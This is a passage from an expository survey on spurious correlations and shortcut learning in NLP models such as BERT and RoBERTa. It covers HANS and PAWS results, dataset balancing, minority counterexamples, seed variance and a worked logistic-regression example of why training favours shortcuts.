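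Invariance also does not fully settle whether a correlation is spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon explains both, so changing the tide would not make the night brighter, but the correlation is stable and could still be useful for prediction.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

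Negation in NLI does not fit neatly into either category. Crowd workers overused it in contradictions, which suggests a bias, but a reader cannot tell whether "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs" without noticing the "don't". In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) describe such features with two probabilities from the study of causation. Let Y(X = x) be the label that an example would have if we set feature X to the value x. In a fixed context c, meaning the rest of the text, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

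$$PN = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y,\ c\big)$$

$$PS = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\ Y \neq y,\ c\big)$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example would lose its label if we changed the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example without the feature or the label would gain the label if we added the feature. Averaging over contexts gives one value of each for the whole dataset.

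A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS), so it is irrelevant to the label. Negation has high PN for contradiction but low PS. For example, "I don't love cats" contains "don't" but is neutral towards "I love dogs". Word overlap also has high PN and low PS, in its case for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with almost anything except a synonym makes the pair neutral. Overlap is therefore usually necessary for entailment in such pairs, but HANS contains thousands of examples in which it is not sufficient.

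Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is the probability of sufficiency, and admit that this makes nearly every feature in language at least slightly spurious. This puts them close to Gardner and colleagues, but the two groups disagree about what a model should do with these features. Joshi and colleagues think a model should ignore the director's name but use "not" together with the words around it. The two kinds of feature therefore need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make a small change that should reverse the label.

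For a necessary feature such as overlap, researchers can also keep the feature fixed and change the context, as HANS does, but this brings in new constructions. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on MNLI and compared HANS with MNLI's own development pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Both models scored at least 96% on the entailment pairs in either set. Their accuracy on the non-entailment pairs depended heavily on the set:

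| Model | HANS, non-entailment | High-overlap MNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

They attribute the difference to constructions that are common in HANS but rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably". This supports the suspicion that HANS scores partly reflect how unfamiliar the sentences are. But the MNLI figures may make the models look better than they are, because those pairs come from the same source as the training data and can contain other cues, such as a negation only in the premise.

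The distinction also matters for debiasing. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap could not predict the label. The model did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy was about the same with and without the marks. They suggest that high-overlap entailments mostly require knowledge of synonyms ("the whole week" and "the entire week"), while low-overlap ones require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. Training on only one group is a harsher test than ordinary balancing, which would keep both groups in the training set.

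Another experiment repeatedly removed information about a feature from the model's internal representation of each pair. Once most of the information about overlap was gone, accuracy on high-overlap non-entailment pairs fell sharply. Removing information about exclamation marks made little difference.

### Can balancing remove the correlations?

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any dataset can be completely free of spurious correlations. In their toy training set of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the condition for a competency problem. But a model can still fit the set by memorising the four word pairs, and would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

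Testing one word at a time cannot find a cue that depends on a combination of words. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) therefore looks for cues by training a simple classifier on all the words and word pairs together.

Balancing the pairs as well would prevent the memorising, but each review in this toy set is just a pair of words. "Not good" would have to be positive half the time, and a model would have nothing left to learn. The same happens in any dataset if we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps what a model needs. They accept that balancing removes some of these correlations and can improve generalization, and they argue only against relying on it to remove them all.

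Schwartz and Stanovsky also think complete balance would be undesirable. Most texts leave a lot unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a model without them would understand less. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between occupations and gender.

In their example of a default going wrong, RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on film reviews, labeled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although the writer might have been disappointed. They would prefer a model to decline to answer in such cases or ask for more context.

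Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested balancing on real data in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They weighted the training examples so that every reasonably common word would occur equally often with each label. They did this for thousands of words at once in SNLI, MNLI, QQP and QNLI (in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question). The method partly worked on three of the datasets but made matters worse on MNLI, which was the most balanced to begin with.

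They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each version of the other three datasets. To test for bias, they took the words most strongly associated with each label, up to 50 per label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They split the test examples containing those words into those with the word's usual label and those with a different one. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 examples with its usual label and 13 with a different one. A permutation test then gave the probability that the model would do at least as well as it did on the examples with the usual label if its errors were spread evenly over both groups.

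The table gives the average distance of the label shares from balance, in percentage points, and the weakest of the three p-values.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Distance for words, before → after | Distance for word pairs, before → after | p-value, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 12.2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ → 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 → 1.2 | 13.4 → 17.3 | 0.05 → 0.76 |
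| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 → 4.7 | 21.5 → 22.4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ → 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 2.2 → 8.4 | – | – |

On SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias became weaker but remained very strong. Small networks that Serrano and colleagues trained from scratch on the reweighted data were also biased, so pre-training was not the only source. The bias may have persisted because balancing single words made a sample of 200 word pairs less balanced in all three datasets, as we would expect from the toy example. Another possible reason is that weighting the 13 unusual "nobody" examples more heavily does not add variety, since the model still has only 13 of them to learn from.

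Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in models. This goes somewhat further than their results. The average imbalance in SNLI fell by only about 30%, although it often fell much more for the words used in the test. On QNLI, where it fell by about 70%, the fine-tuned models no longer showed significant bias, though the evidence of bias had been weak from the start. The p-values also do not measure the size of the accuracy gap. And a model with no bias could still do worse on the unusual examples if they were harder or more often mislabelled, a possibility the paper raises.

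### The same feature under different shifts

A correlation in the training data lowers an OOD score only if the model relies on it and the correlation is weaker or reversed in the test data. For example, a model that labels every pizza sentence positive and every sushi sentence negative scores 80% if α is 0.6. It would score 80% again in another town with the same tastes, but 20% in the town that prefers sushi. The training set and the model are the same in both comparisons, so we cannot predict the size of the drop from the dataset's bias alone.

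Some spurious features may do no harm under any distribution shift because models do not readily learn them. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that, to separate harmful features from harmless ones, researchers need to consider both how easily a model learns a feature and how the feature's relation to the label changes.

Ignoring a necessary feature can hurt a model as much as relying on it too heavily. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that the link between negation and contradiction does not appear in text written in more natural conditions than crowdsourcing. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a "not" will therefore lose accuracy on natural text, but a model that cannot use "not" at all will make mistakes on both crowdsourced and natural text.

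Joshi and colleagues point out that a model trained on perfectly balanced data can still fail on negation because it has never learned how "not" combines with other words, as in a double negative. It would then get double negatives wrong in any dataset, and its OOD score would fall if the new text contained more of them. Removing a correlation between "not" and the label would not teach the model what a double negative means.

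## Why do pre-trained models resist some shortcuts and not others?

Most training sets contain a few examples that contradict their shortcuts. Tu and colleagues (2020) argue that a pre-trained model resists a shortcut when it can learn enough from these minority examples. They test two shortcuts: answering "entailment" for NLI pairs with high word overlap, and answering "paraphrase" for question pairs made of the same words.

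### Pre-training helped on HANS but hardly on PAWS

Tu and colleagues compared five models. Four were the pre-trained base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and the fifth was a BERT-base with random starting values and no pre-training. BERT-base has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and BERT-large has 340 million. RoBERTa uses the same two designs, but its developers pre-trained it on about 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT.

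They fine-tuned each model five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted up to 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and they kept the version with the best ID score. The challenge set was HANS for models trained on MNLI and 677 pairs from the Quora part of PAWS for models trained on QQP.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | QQP (ID) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
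| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Without pre-training, the model scored at chance on HANS. Pre-training raised the score, and larger models and more pre-training text raised it further. On PAWS, every model scored below 50%, while always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 72%, because only about 28% of these test pairs are paraphrases. The model without pre-training beat BERT-base on PAWS, but probably only because it applied the shortcut less consistently.

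The HANS averages also combine very different scores on the two halves of the test. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) fine-tuned a BERT-base model that scored 63.9% on HANS, close to the 62.5% in the table. It got 98.5% of the entailment pairs right but only 29.3% of the non-entailment pairs. A HANS score in the low sixties therefore means the model still follows the shortcut most of the time.

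### What happens without the minority examples

MNLI contains 727 non-entailment pairs with complete word overlap, like those in HANS. Tu and colleagues therefore doubted that the HANS results could be explained by pre-training teaching a model enough English to handle patterns missing from its fine-tuning data.

To test whether these pairs mattered, they removed MNLI's non-entailment examples in order of word overlap, starting with the highest, and fine-tuned the models again after each cut. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and by the time they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pre-trained models were close to chance. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. Removing the same number of random examples did not change the scores.

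This is good evidence that the models needed high-overlap counterexamples to do better than chance on HANS. The random removals rule out the smaller training set as the cause. The cut removed examples from only two of the three labels, but if the labels were balanced to begin with, this raised the share of entailments by only about two points.

It is less clear which examples the models needed. The largest cut removed about 25,000 pairs, but only 727 of those had complete overlap, and the rest had at least one word in the hypothesis that was not in the premise. The models must therefore have learned something from pairs that only partly resemble HANS, unless removing the 727 caused the whole fall.

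Removing counterexamples also makes the shortcut more accurate on the training data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that about 11% of the MNLI pairs that fit the lexical overlap pattern contradict the rule. Without those pairs, the rule is correct on every training pair it applies to, so training no longer penalizes a model for using it. A useful further test would remove both counterexamples and high-overlap entailment pairs, in proportions that keep the rule's accuracy the same. This would separate the effect of having few counterexamples from the effect of having a nearly perfect shortcut.

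The scores on the three parts of HANS also fit the explanation. About 85% of the 727 pairs from MNLI are counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, and few are counterexamples to the other two. BERT-base did best on the lexical overlap part of HANS, scoring 75.8%, compared with 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part.

Rajaee and colleagues found something similar when they tested models on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap. BERT-base correctly classified only 13.3% of non-entailment pairs with complete overlap, compared with 83.0% of those with at least 80% but less than complete overlap. The model may have done better on the second group because training sets contain many more non-entailment pairs of that kind, but those pairs may also be easier. A model can tell that "two men in wheelchairs" and "two women in wheelchairs" differ by comparing one word, whereas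 a pair with complete overlap often requires it to keep track of who did what.

The same comparison also revealed a shortcut at low word overlap. On pairs with some overlap but less than 20%, BERT-base got 96.7% of the non-entailments right but only 55.5% of the entailments. It had learned that few shared words mean "non-entailment", and HANS cannot detect this because all of its pairs have high overlap.

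Rajaee and colleagues also ran a removal experiment, and its results seem to contradict those of the 2020 experiment. They used a method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), which fine-tunes a model on all of MNLI and then for a few more epochs on examples that a much simpler model never learned or learned and then forgot. These 66,000 examples include a higher share of minority examples than MNLI as a whole. They removed some of the minority examples before this extra training. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs for which the heuristic fails.

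| Extra training after MNLI | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| All 66,000 examples | 55.9% | 69.7% |
| Without 782 non-entailments with complete overlap | 50.3% | 66.1% |
| Without 6,350 non-entailments with at least 80% overlap | 51.1% | 60.8% |

They conclude that minority examples are not the main reason the method works. This seems right for BERT-base, which kept most of its improvement, but less so for RoBERTa-base, which lost about 9 of the 21 points it had gained. Some of the improvement may also come from the models answering "non-entailment" more often in general, since accuracy on the entailment half of HANS fell from 98.5% to 91.8% for BERT-base and to 88.1% for RoBERTa-base.

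The experiment does not refute Tu and colleagues, because both models had already trained on every minority example in the first stage, and the second stage only removed a chance to see them again. It does suggest that other examples can help a model use counterexamples it has already seen.

### Models learn minority examples late

BERT-base reached its final accuracy on MNLI and QQP after about three epochs, but its scores on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. To explain this, Tu and colleagues looked at MNLI's non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The model's error on these pairs fell more slowly than its average error and took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On held-out pairs of the same kind, accuracy levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out pairs.

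Researchers often stop fine-tuning when the ID score stops improving, but BERT-base was still learning the minority examples at that point. This learning barely changed the ID score because these examples are such a small part of the test set.

The shortcut appears very early in fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task so that they could test BERT without fine-tuning it. It scored 57.5% on the entailment half of HANS and 53.1% on the other half, so it did not strongly favour either answer. With 32 training examples, the scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. They infer that the bias comes from fine-tuning and not from pre-training. However, BERT scored only 42.0% on MNLI before fine-tuning, and a model that is close to guessing has little opportunity to show a bias.

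Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models after one epoch and after six. The table shows each model's median accuracy over six fine-tuning runs on the lexical overlap part of HANS, first where the heuristic is right, then where it is wrong.

| Model | After one epoch (right / wrong) | After six epochs (right / wrong) | Average of the two |
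|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% / 3.6% | 62.0% / 43.5% | 50% → 53% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% / 27.6% | 82.6% / 68.0% | 59% → 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% / 9.7% | 98.0% / 76.8% | 55% → 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% / 81.4% | 99.6% / 92.4% | 91% → 96% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap between a model's accuracy on one half of the examples and its accuracy on the other. BERT-base's gap fell from 93.7 points to 18.5, but it lost on one half most of what it gained on the other, so it had largely gone from using the shortcut to guessing. RoBERTa-base is a much better example of what longer training can do, since it learned to reject the false entailments and still accepted nearly all the true ones.

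Bandel and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from rare examples because they may be better at learning rare patterns in general. Before any fine-tuning, the team measured how well each pre-trained model predicted sentences it had not seen. The large models had only 4% to 8% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the base models on common kinds of sentences, but 15% to 33% lower perplexity on improbable ones. This evidence is a correlation across two pairs of models.

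Results on longer fine-tuning are mixed. When Rajaee and colleagues increased training from 3 epochs to 20, BERT-base's HANS score rose only from 63.9% to 65.8%, and RoBERTa-base's fell from 73.3% to 73.0%. After 3 epochs, their models already scored about as high as Tu and colleagues' models did after longer training. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning BERT-base for more than 10 epochs significantly improved its HANS scores in every setting tested. Longer training probably helps on average, but the size of the benefit varies a good deal between sets of runs.

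### Why PAWS stays hard

QQP contains 247 pairs of questions that use the same words but are not paraphrases, about 0.07% of its examples. The corresponding pairs make up about 0.2% of MNLI. Scarcity alone could explain some of the low scores on PAWS, but Tu and colleagues argue that the QQP pairs are also harder to learn from.

They tested this by fine-tuning models on the challenge sets, with 11,990 examples from each, and measuring accuracy as the number of examples grew. On HANS, every model quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and was only about 90% even with all the examples. A lack of counterexamples cannot explain the slow progress on PAWS, since the training pairs came from PAWS itself.

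Sentences in PAWS are longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and more complex. A parse tree shows how a sentence divides into phrases within phrases, and its average height is 11.4 levels in PAWS and 7.5 in HANS. One PAWS pair differs only in that "poor" and "rich" swap places in "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" A model has to work out which adjective goes with which condition to notice that the question has changed. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both did worse on PAWS as sentences got longer and trees got taller.

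Part of the contrast comes from how researchers made the two sets. A model can reach 100% on HANS by memorising its 30 templates, each of which will occur many times in a random sample of 11,990 examples. PAWS has no such small set of patterns. The learning curves show that PAWS is harder to learn, but not how much of the difficulty comes from complex sentences and how much from greater variety.

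Dataset bias and hardness act together in PAWS. Counterexamples are so rare in QQP that the shortcut usually works, and the model learns less from each one because the difference in meaning is hard to detect. Both effects reduce a(g), the model's accuracy on the group that contradicts the shortcut, in the weighted sum from the beginning. The number of minority examples a model needs therefore depends on the pattern, and 727 examples of one kind may help more than several thousand of another.

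Larger models and longer training did not solve PAWS in Bandel and colleagues' experiments either. Their best model, ELECTRA-large, got 56.6% of the Quora part right after six epochs. It correctly classified 93.7% of the paraphrases but only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases. The same approach had raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on HANS to 96%.

### Multi-task learning

Adding counterexamples to the training data can work well, but researchers have to identify the shortcut first. Tu and colleagues tried multi-task learning, in which a model trains on several datasets at once. The datasets share the pre-trained network, but each has its own final layer that turns the network's output into a label. For paraphrase identification, they trained on QQP with MNLI, SNLI and HANS. For NLI, they trained on MNLI with SNLI, QQP and 60,000 pairs from PAWS.

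| Model | Challenge set | One task | Several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| BERT-base | PAWS, Quora part | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| BERT-base | PAWS, Wikipedia part | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS, Quora part | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS, Wikipedia part | 49.6% | 57.7% |

Multi-task learning improved every PAWS score, but on HANS it helped only BERT-base. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa was already learning what it could from MNLI's minority examples. BERT-base improved mostly on the lexical overlap part of HANS, from 75.8% to 89.5%, and hardly at all on the subsequence part. On the ID tests, QQP scores rose slightly and MNLI scores fell by about one point. The PAWS scores are still poor. On the Quora part, both models score well below the 72% they would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

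These gains seem to have come partly from ordinary datasets, and not only from the added challenge set teaching the model to distrust overlap. Leaving HANS out of the paraphrase training lowered the PAWS score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. For NLI, leaving out PAWS lowered the HANS score by 3.6 points and leaving out QQP lowered it by 5.0. The standard deviations in those two NLI experiments were about as large as the differences, so we cannot tell which dataset helped more.

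Tu and colleagues think multi-task learning helps a model learn more from the minority examples in its main dataset. When they removed 228 non-paraphrases with complete word overlap from QQP and repeated the multi-task training, BERT-base's score on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs instead lowered it only to 44.3%, as did removing the 727 minority examples from MNLI.

The experiment shows that the 228 pairs matter to the multi-task model, which is remarkable given that they make up only 0.06% of the training set. But it does not fully establish the paper's explanation that these pairs account for nearly all of the model's advantage. Without them, the multi-task model scored 38.2%, only slightly better than the single-task model's 36.1%, but the single-task model had still trained on them. If it too would have lost several points without them, then multi-task learning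 provides a benefit that does not depend on QQP's minority examples.

### Can models generalize without any counterexamples?

Tu and colleagues conclude that neither pre-training nor multi-task learning lets a model extrapolate to patterns missing from its training data. They tested two tasks and two closely related shortcuts, and they acknowledge that partly hand-built challenge sets test only specific kinds of distribution shift. Later experiments have shown that their conclusion is too general.

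In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 classification tasks in which two rules fit the training data perfectly. In one task, every training sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences with label 0 had neither. They then tested the models on sentences with only one of the two features, to see whether each model had learned the grammatical rule about the verb or the surface rule about "the".

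They first checked that each model could learn the grammatical feature when no shortcut was available. They then scored each model from −1 (always follows the surface rule) to 1 (always follows the grammatical rule). RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words, quite often followed the grammatical rule even though no training example contradicted the shortcut. Models they pre-trained on a billion words or fewer mostly followed the surface rule.

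Among the smaller models, those pre-trained on a billion words switched to the grammatical rule when 0.1% to 0.3% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. Those pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pre-trained on a million never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences. These results support the view that minority examples matter, but they also show that a model with enough pre-training sometimes needs none.

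In experiments by Warstadt and colleagues, most models ignored sentence length and used the grammatical rule, even without counterexamples, but they strongly favoured the shortcut when the surface feature was capitalisation. We therefore cannot predict what a model will learn just from how well each rule fits the data. The grammatical features in these tasks are much simpler than entailment, and the researchers expect models to need more data to learn a preference for features as complex as those in NLI.

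In *Assessing Combinational Generalization of Language Models in Biased Scenarios*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2022) used a task closer to ordinary ones. They added a sentence such as "It is great" to Yelp reviews, and the model had to decide whether it matched the review. In training, positive reviews came only with "It is great" and negative ones only with "It is terrible", so both always matched. Neutral reviews came with either sentence and never matched. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking only whether the review was neutral.

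The test included positive reviews with "It is terrible" and negative reviews with "It is great", which this shortcut always gets wrong. RoBERTa-large got 83% and 84% of these right, with no such counterexamples in training. In a version built from MNLI, it got only 46% and 38%, and BERT-base got 15% and 27%. Fang and colleagues suggest that models can combine familiar parts in new ways when the meaning of each part is easy to determine, as it is in a restaurant review. The difference between HANS and PAWS also suggests that the difficulty of the task affects how much help a model needs to avoid a shortcut.

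They also found that fine-tuning BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on Yelp for too many epochs lowered accuracy on the new combinations. This seems to conflict with the finding that longer training improves accuracy on HANS. The results may differ because MNLI has counterexamples for a model to learn during the later epochs, whereas the Yelp training set had none, so further training could only strengthen the shortcut.

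A model may also transfer what it learns about one shortcut to another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned models that process both images and text on examples of many different spurious correlations. Their accuracy improved on correlations absent from the fine-tuning data, but fell on ordinary examples. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data recovered much of that loss but reduced the improvement somewhat. This is a kind of extrapolation, although it depends on training with a wide range of other counterexamples.

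*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of a spurious correlation between 10% and 90% in tasks such as mathematical reasoning and answering questions about documents. The models often did worse when the correlation was stronger, but not always. More counterexamples therefore seem to help newer models too, but how much depends on the task and the training method.

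### Different results from the same data

Minority examples don't fully determine whether a model relies on a shortcut, since models trained on the same data can behave differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times for three epochs each, changing only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their scores on HANS pairs in which the subject and object change places ranged from 0% to 66%.

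These models all trained on the same 727 minority examples. The examples made it possible to learn something better than the shortcut, but how far each model did so depended on chance. This also makes small differences between studies hard to interpret, because an average over three or five runs can move by several points depending on the seeds. Such variation may partly explain the disagreement about 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

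Longer training does not rescue every run. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied MNLI models from that set of 100 and their own BERT models trained on QQP. They took the parameters of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and mixed them in different proportions:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

When both models relied on the lexical overlap shortcut, or when neither did, the mixtures worked about as well on MNLI as the originals. When only one relied on it, the mixtures did worse. The two kinds of model therefore lie in separate regions, and moving directly from one to the other would make a model worse at its training task. On QQP, shortcut-using models near the edge of their region sometimes moved out of it with more training, but those near the centre moved further in.

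Models that resist one shortcut can also be more likely to use another. In the MNLI experiments of Juneja and colleagues, models that did well on lexical overlap tended to fall for the constituent heuristic, which requires some knowledge of grammar. Models that did well on the constituent cases more often ignored word order. A good score on one part of HANS therefore does not show that a model has stopped using shortcuts.

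Results still vary between runs with newer software. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base with standard fine-tuning averaged 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The standard deviation was 0.2 points on MNLI and 9.8 points on those HANS pairs.

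## Why does training favour the shortcut?

BERT learned MNLI's minority examples well after it learned the shortcut. A classifier with two weights does the same, and is simple enough that we can calculate every step of its training.

### A classifier with two weights

Suppose every example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut feature x_s has size 1, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of examples. The reliable feature x_r has size 0.3, and its sign always agrees. A logistic classifier gives the correct label the probability

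$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = y\,(w_s x_s + w_r x_r)$$

Here w_s and w_r are the weights. The margin m is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is more confident. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p. With a learning rate of 1, each step on the whole training set adds the average of (1 − p)yx to a weight, where x is the value of that weight's feature. Examples with the lowest p therefore have the most influence.

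Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every example. The first step adds 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45 to the shortcut weight and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the reliable one. Examples that fit the shortcut now have a margin of 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.495 and a p of 0.62. Minority examples have a margin of −0.45 + 0.045 = −0.405 and a p of 0.40, so the first step makes the classifier worse on them.

The last column of the table divides the shortcut's contribution to the score by the reliable feature's.

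| Steps | Shortcut weight | Reliable weight | p, majority | p, minority | Shortcut ÷ reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 2.46 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 4.1 |
| 260 | 1.84 | 6.1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1.48 | 19.8 | >0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.47 | 35 | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.14 |

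Training initially favours the shortcut because it is larger, even though it is less accurate. Size here represents how easily a model can use a feature. If the reliable feature also had size 1, the first step would give it a weight of 0.5, and the classifier would get every example right from then on.

As p approaches 1 for the majority examples, their gradients shrink, while those of the minority examples stay large. The shortcut weight peaks at about 2.5 after about 45 steps. At that point each minority example has a gradient 19 times as large as a majority example's, but there are 19 times as many majority examples, so the two groups' effects on this weight cancel out. After that the minority has slightly more influence on the shortcut weight, which starts to fall. Both groups increase the reliable weight throughout.

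After about 260 steps, the classifier gets the minority examples right. Before that, it scores 95% on an ID test but only 5% on a test in which the shortcut agrees with the label 5% of the time. Even after 1,000 steps, it would get minority examples wrong if the shortcut feature were three times as large in the test. The shortcut weight settles near ½ ln 19, or 1.47, instead of returning to zero, while the reliable weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

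Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a general version of this result and call the effect statistical skew. On data like this, the ratio in the last column shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

They also looked for statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplication adds no information, but the networks trained with the duplicates were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

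### What carries over to deep networks

Gradients from the majority examples also shrink in deep networks. In any network trained with two labels and cross-entropy loss, each example's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have little further influence.

Feature sizes are not fixed in a deep network, which computes its own features and changes them during training. A pre-trained model starts with many features that are already useful. A large network also may not eventually shift towards the reliable feature, because it may fit the minority examples in another way.

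LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a case between these extremes, in which a network with two layers of weights has to learn its own features. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs are equal, so neither input alone determines it. A third input is a shortcut that usually equals the label.

The network provably learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut then suppresses learning of the real rule. If the minority's share of the data becomes small enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even with roughly as much data as would be enough to learn the rule without the shortcut.

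When the minority share stays constant, the evidence comes from simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In simulations with a large enough minority, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, as in the worked example, and some neurons picked up the real rule after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut. In the idealised calculation, the real rule grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

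where λ is the minority share. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are minority examples and 0.09 when 1% are, so rare counterexamples can delay learning for a long time without preventing it.

### Simple features come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that networks learn a linear function before a non-linear one in the first epoch. It also cites experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks relied more on a feature that a linear classifier could extract than on a non-linear feature that predicted the label better.

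Simplicity bias fits the word-overlap shortcut well, since counting shared words is much simpler than working out who did what to whom. But Puli and colleagues object that it describes only the beginning of training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more accurate feature later. It also does not explain why a network prefers one linear feature over another, as in the worked example.

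*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on the order of learning. It treats learning as compression, which minimises the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. As the training set grows, a learner should switch from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only once the switch shortens the corrections by more than it lengthens the rule.

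Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time, so that correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per example. If a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut, it needs fewer bits in total than the shortcut plus its corrections after about 3,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 99.8% of the time, this takes about 48,000 examples.

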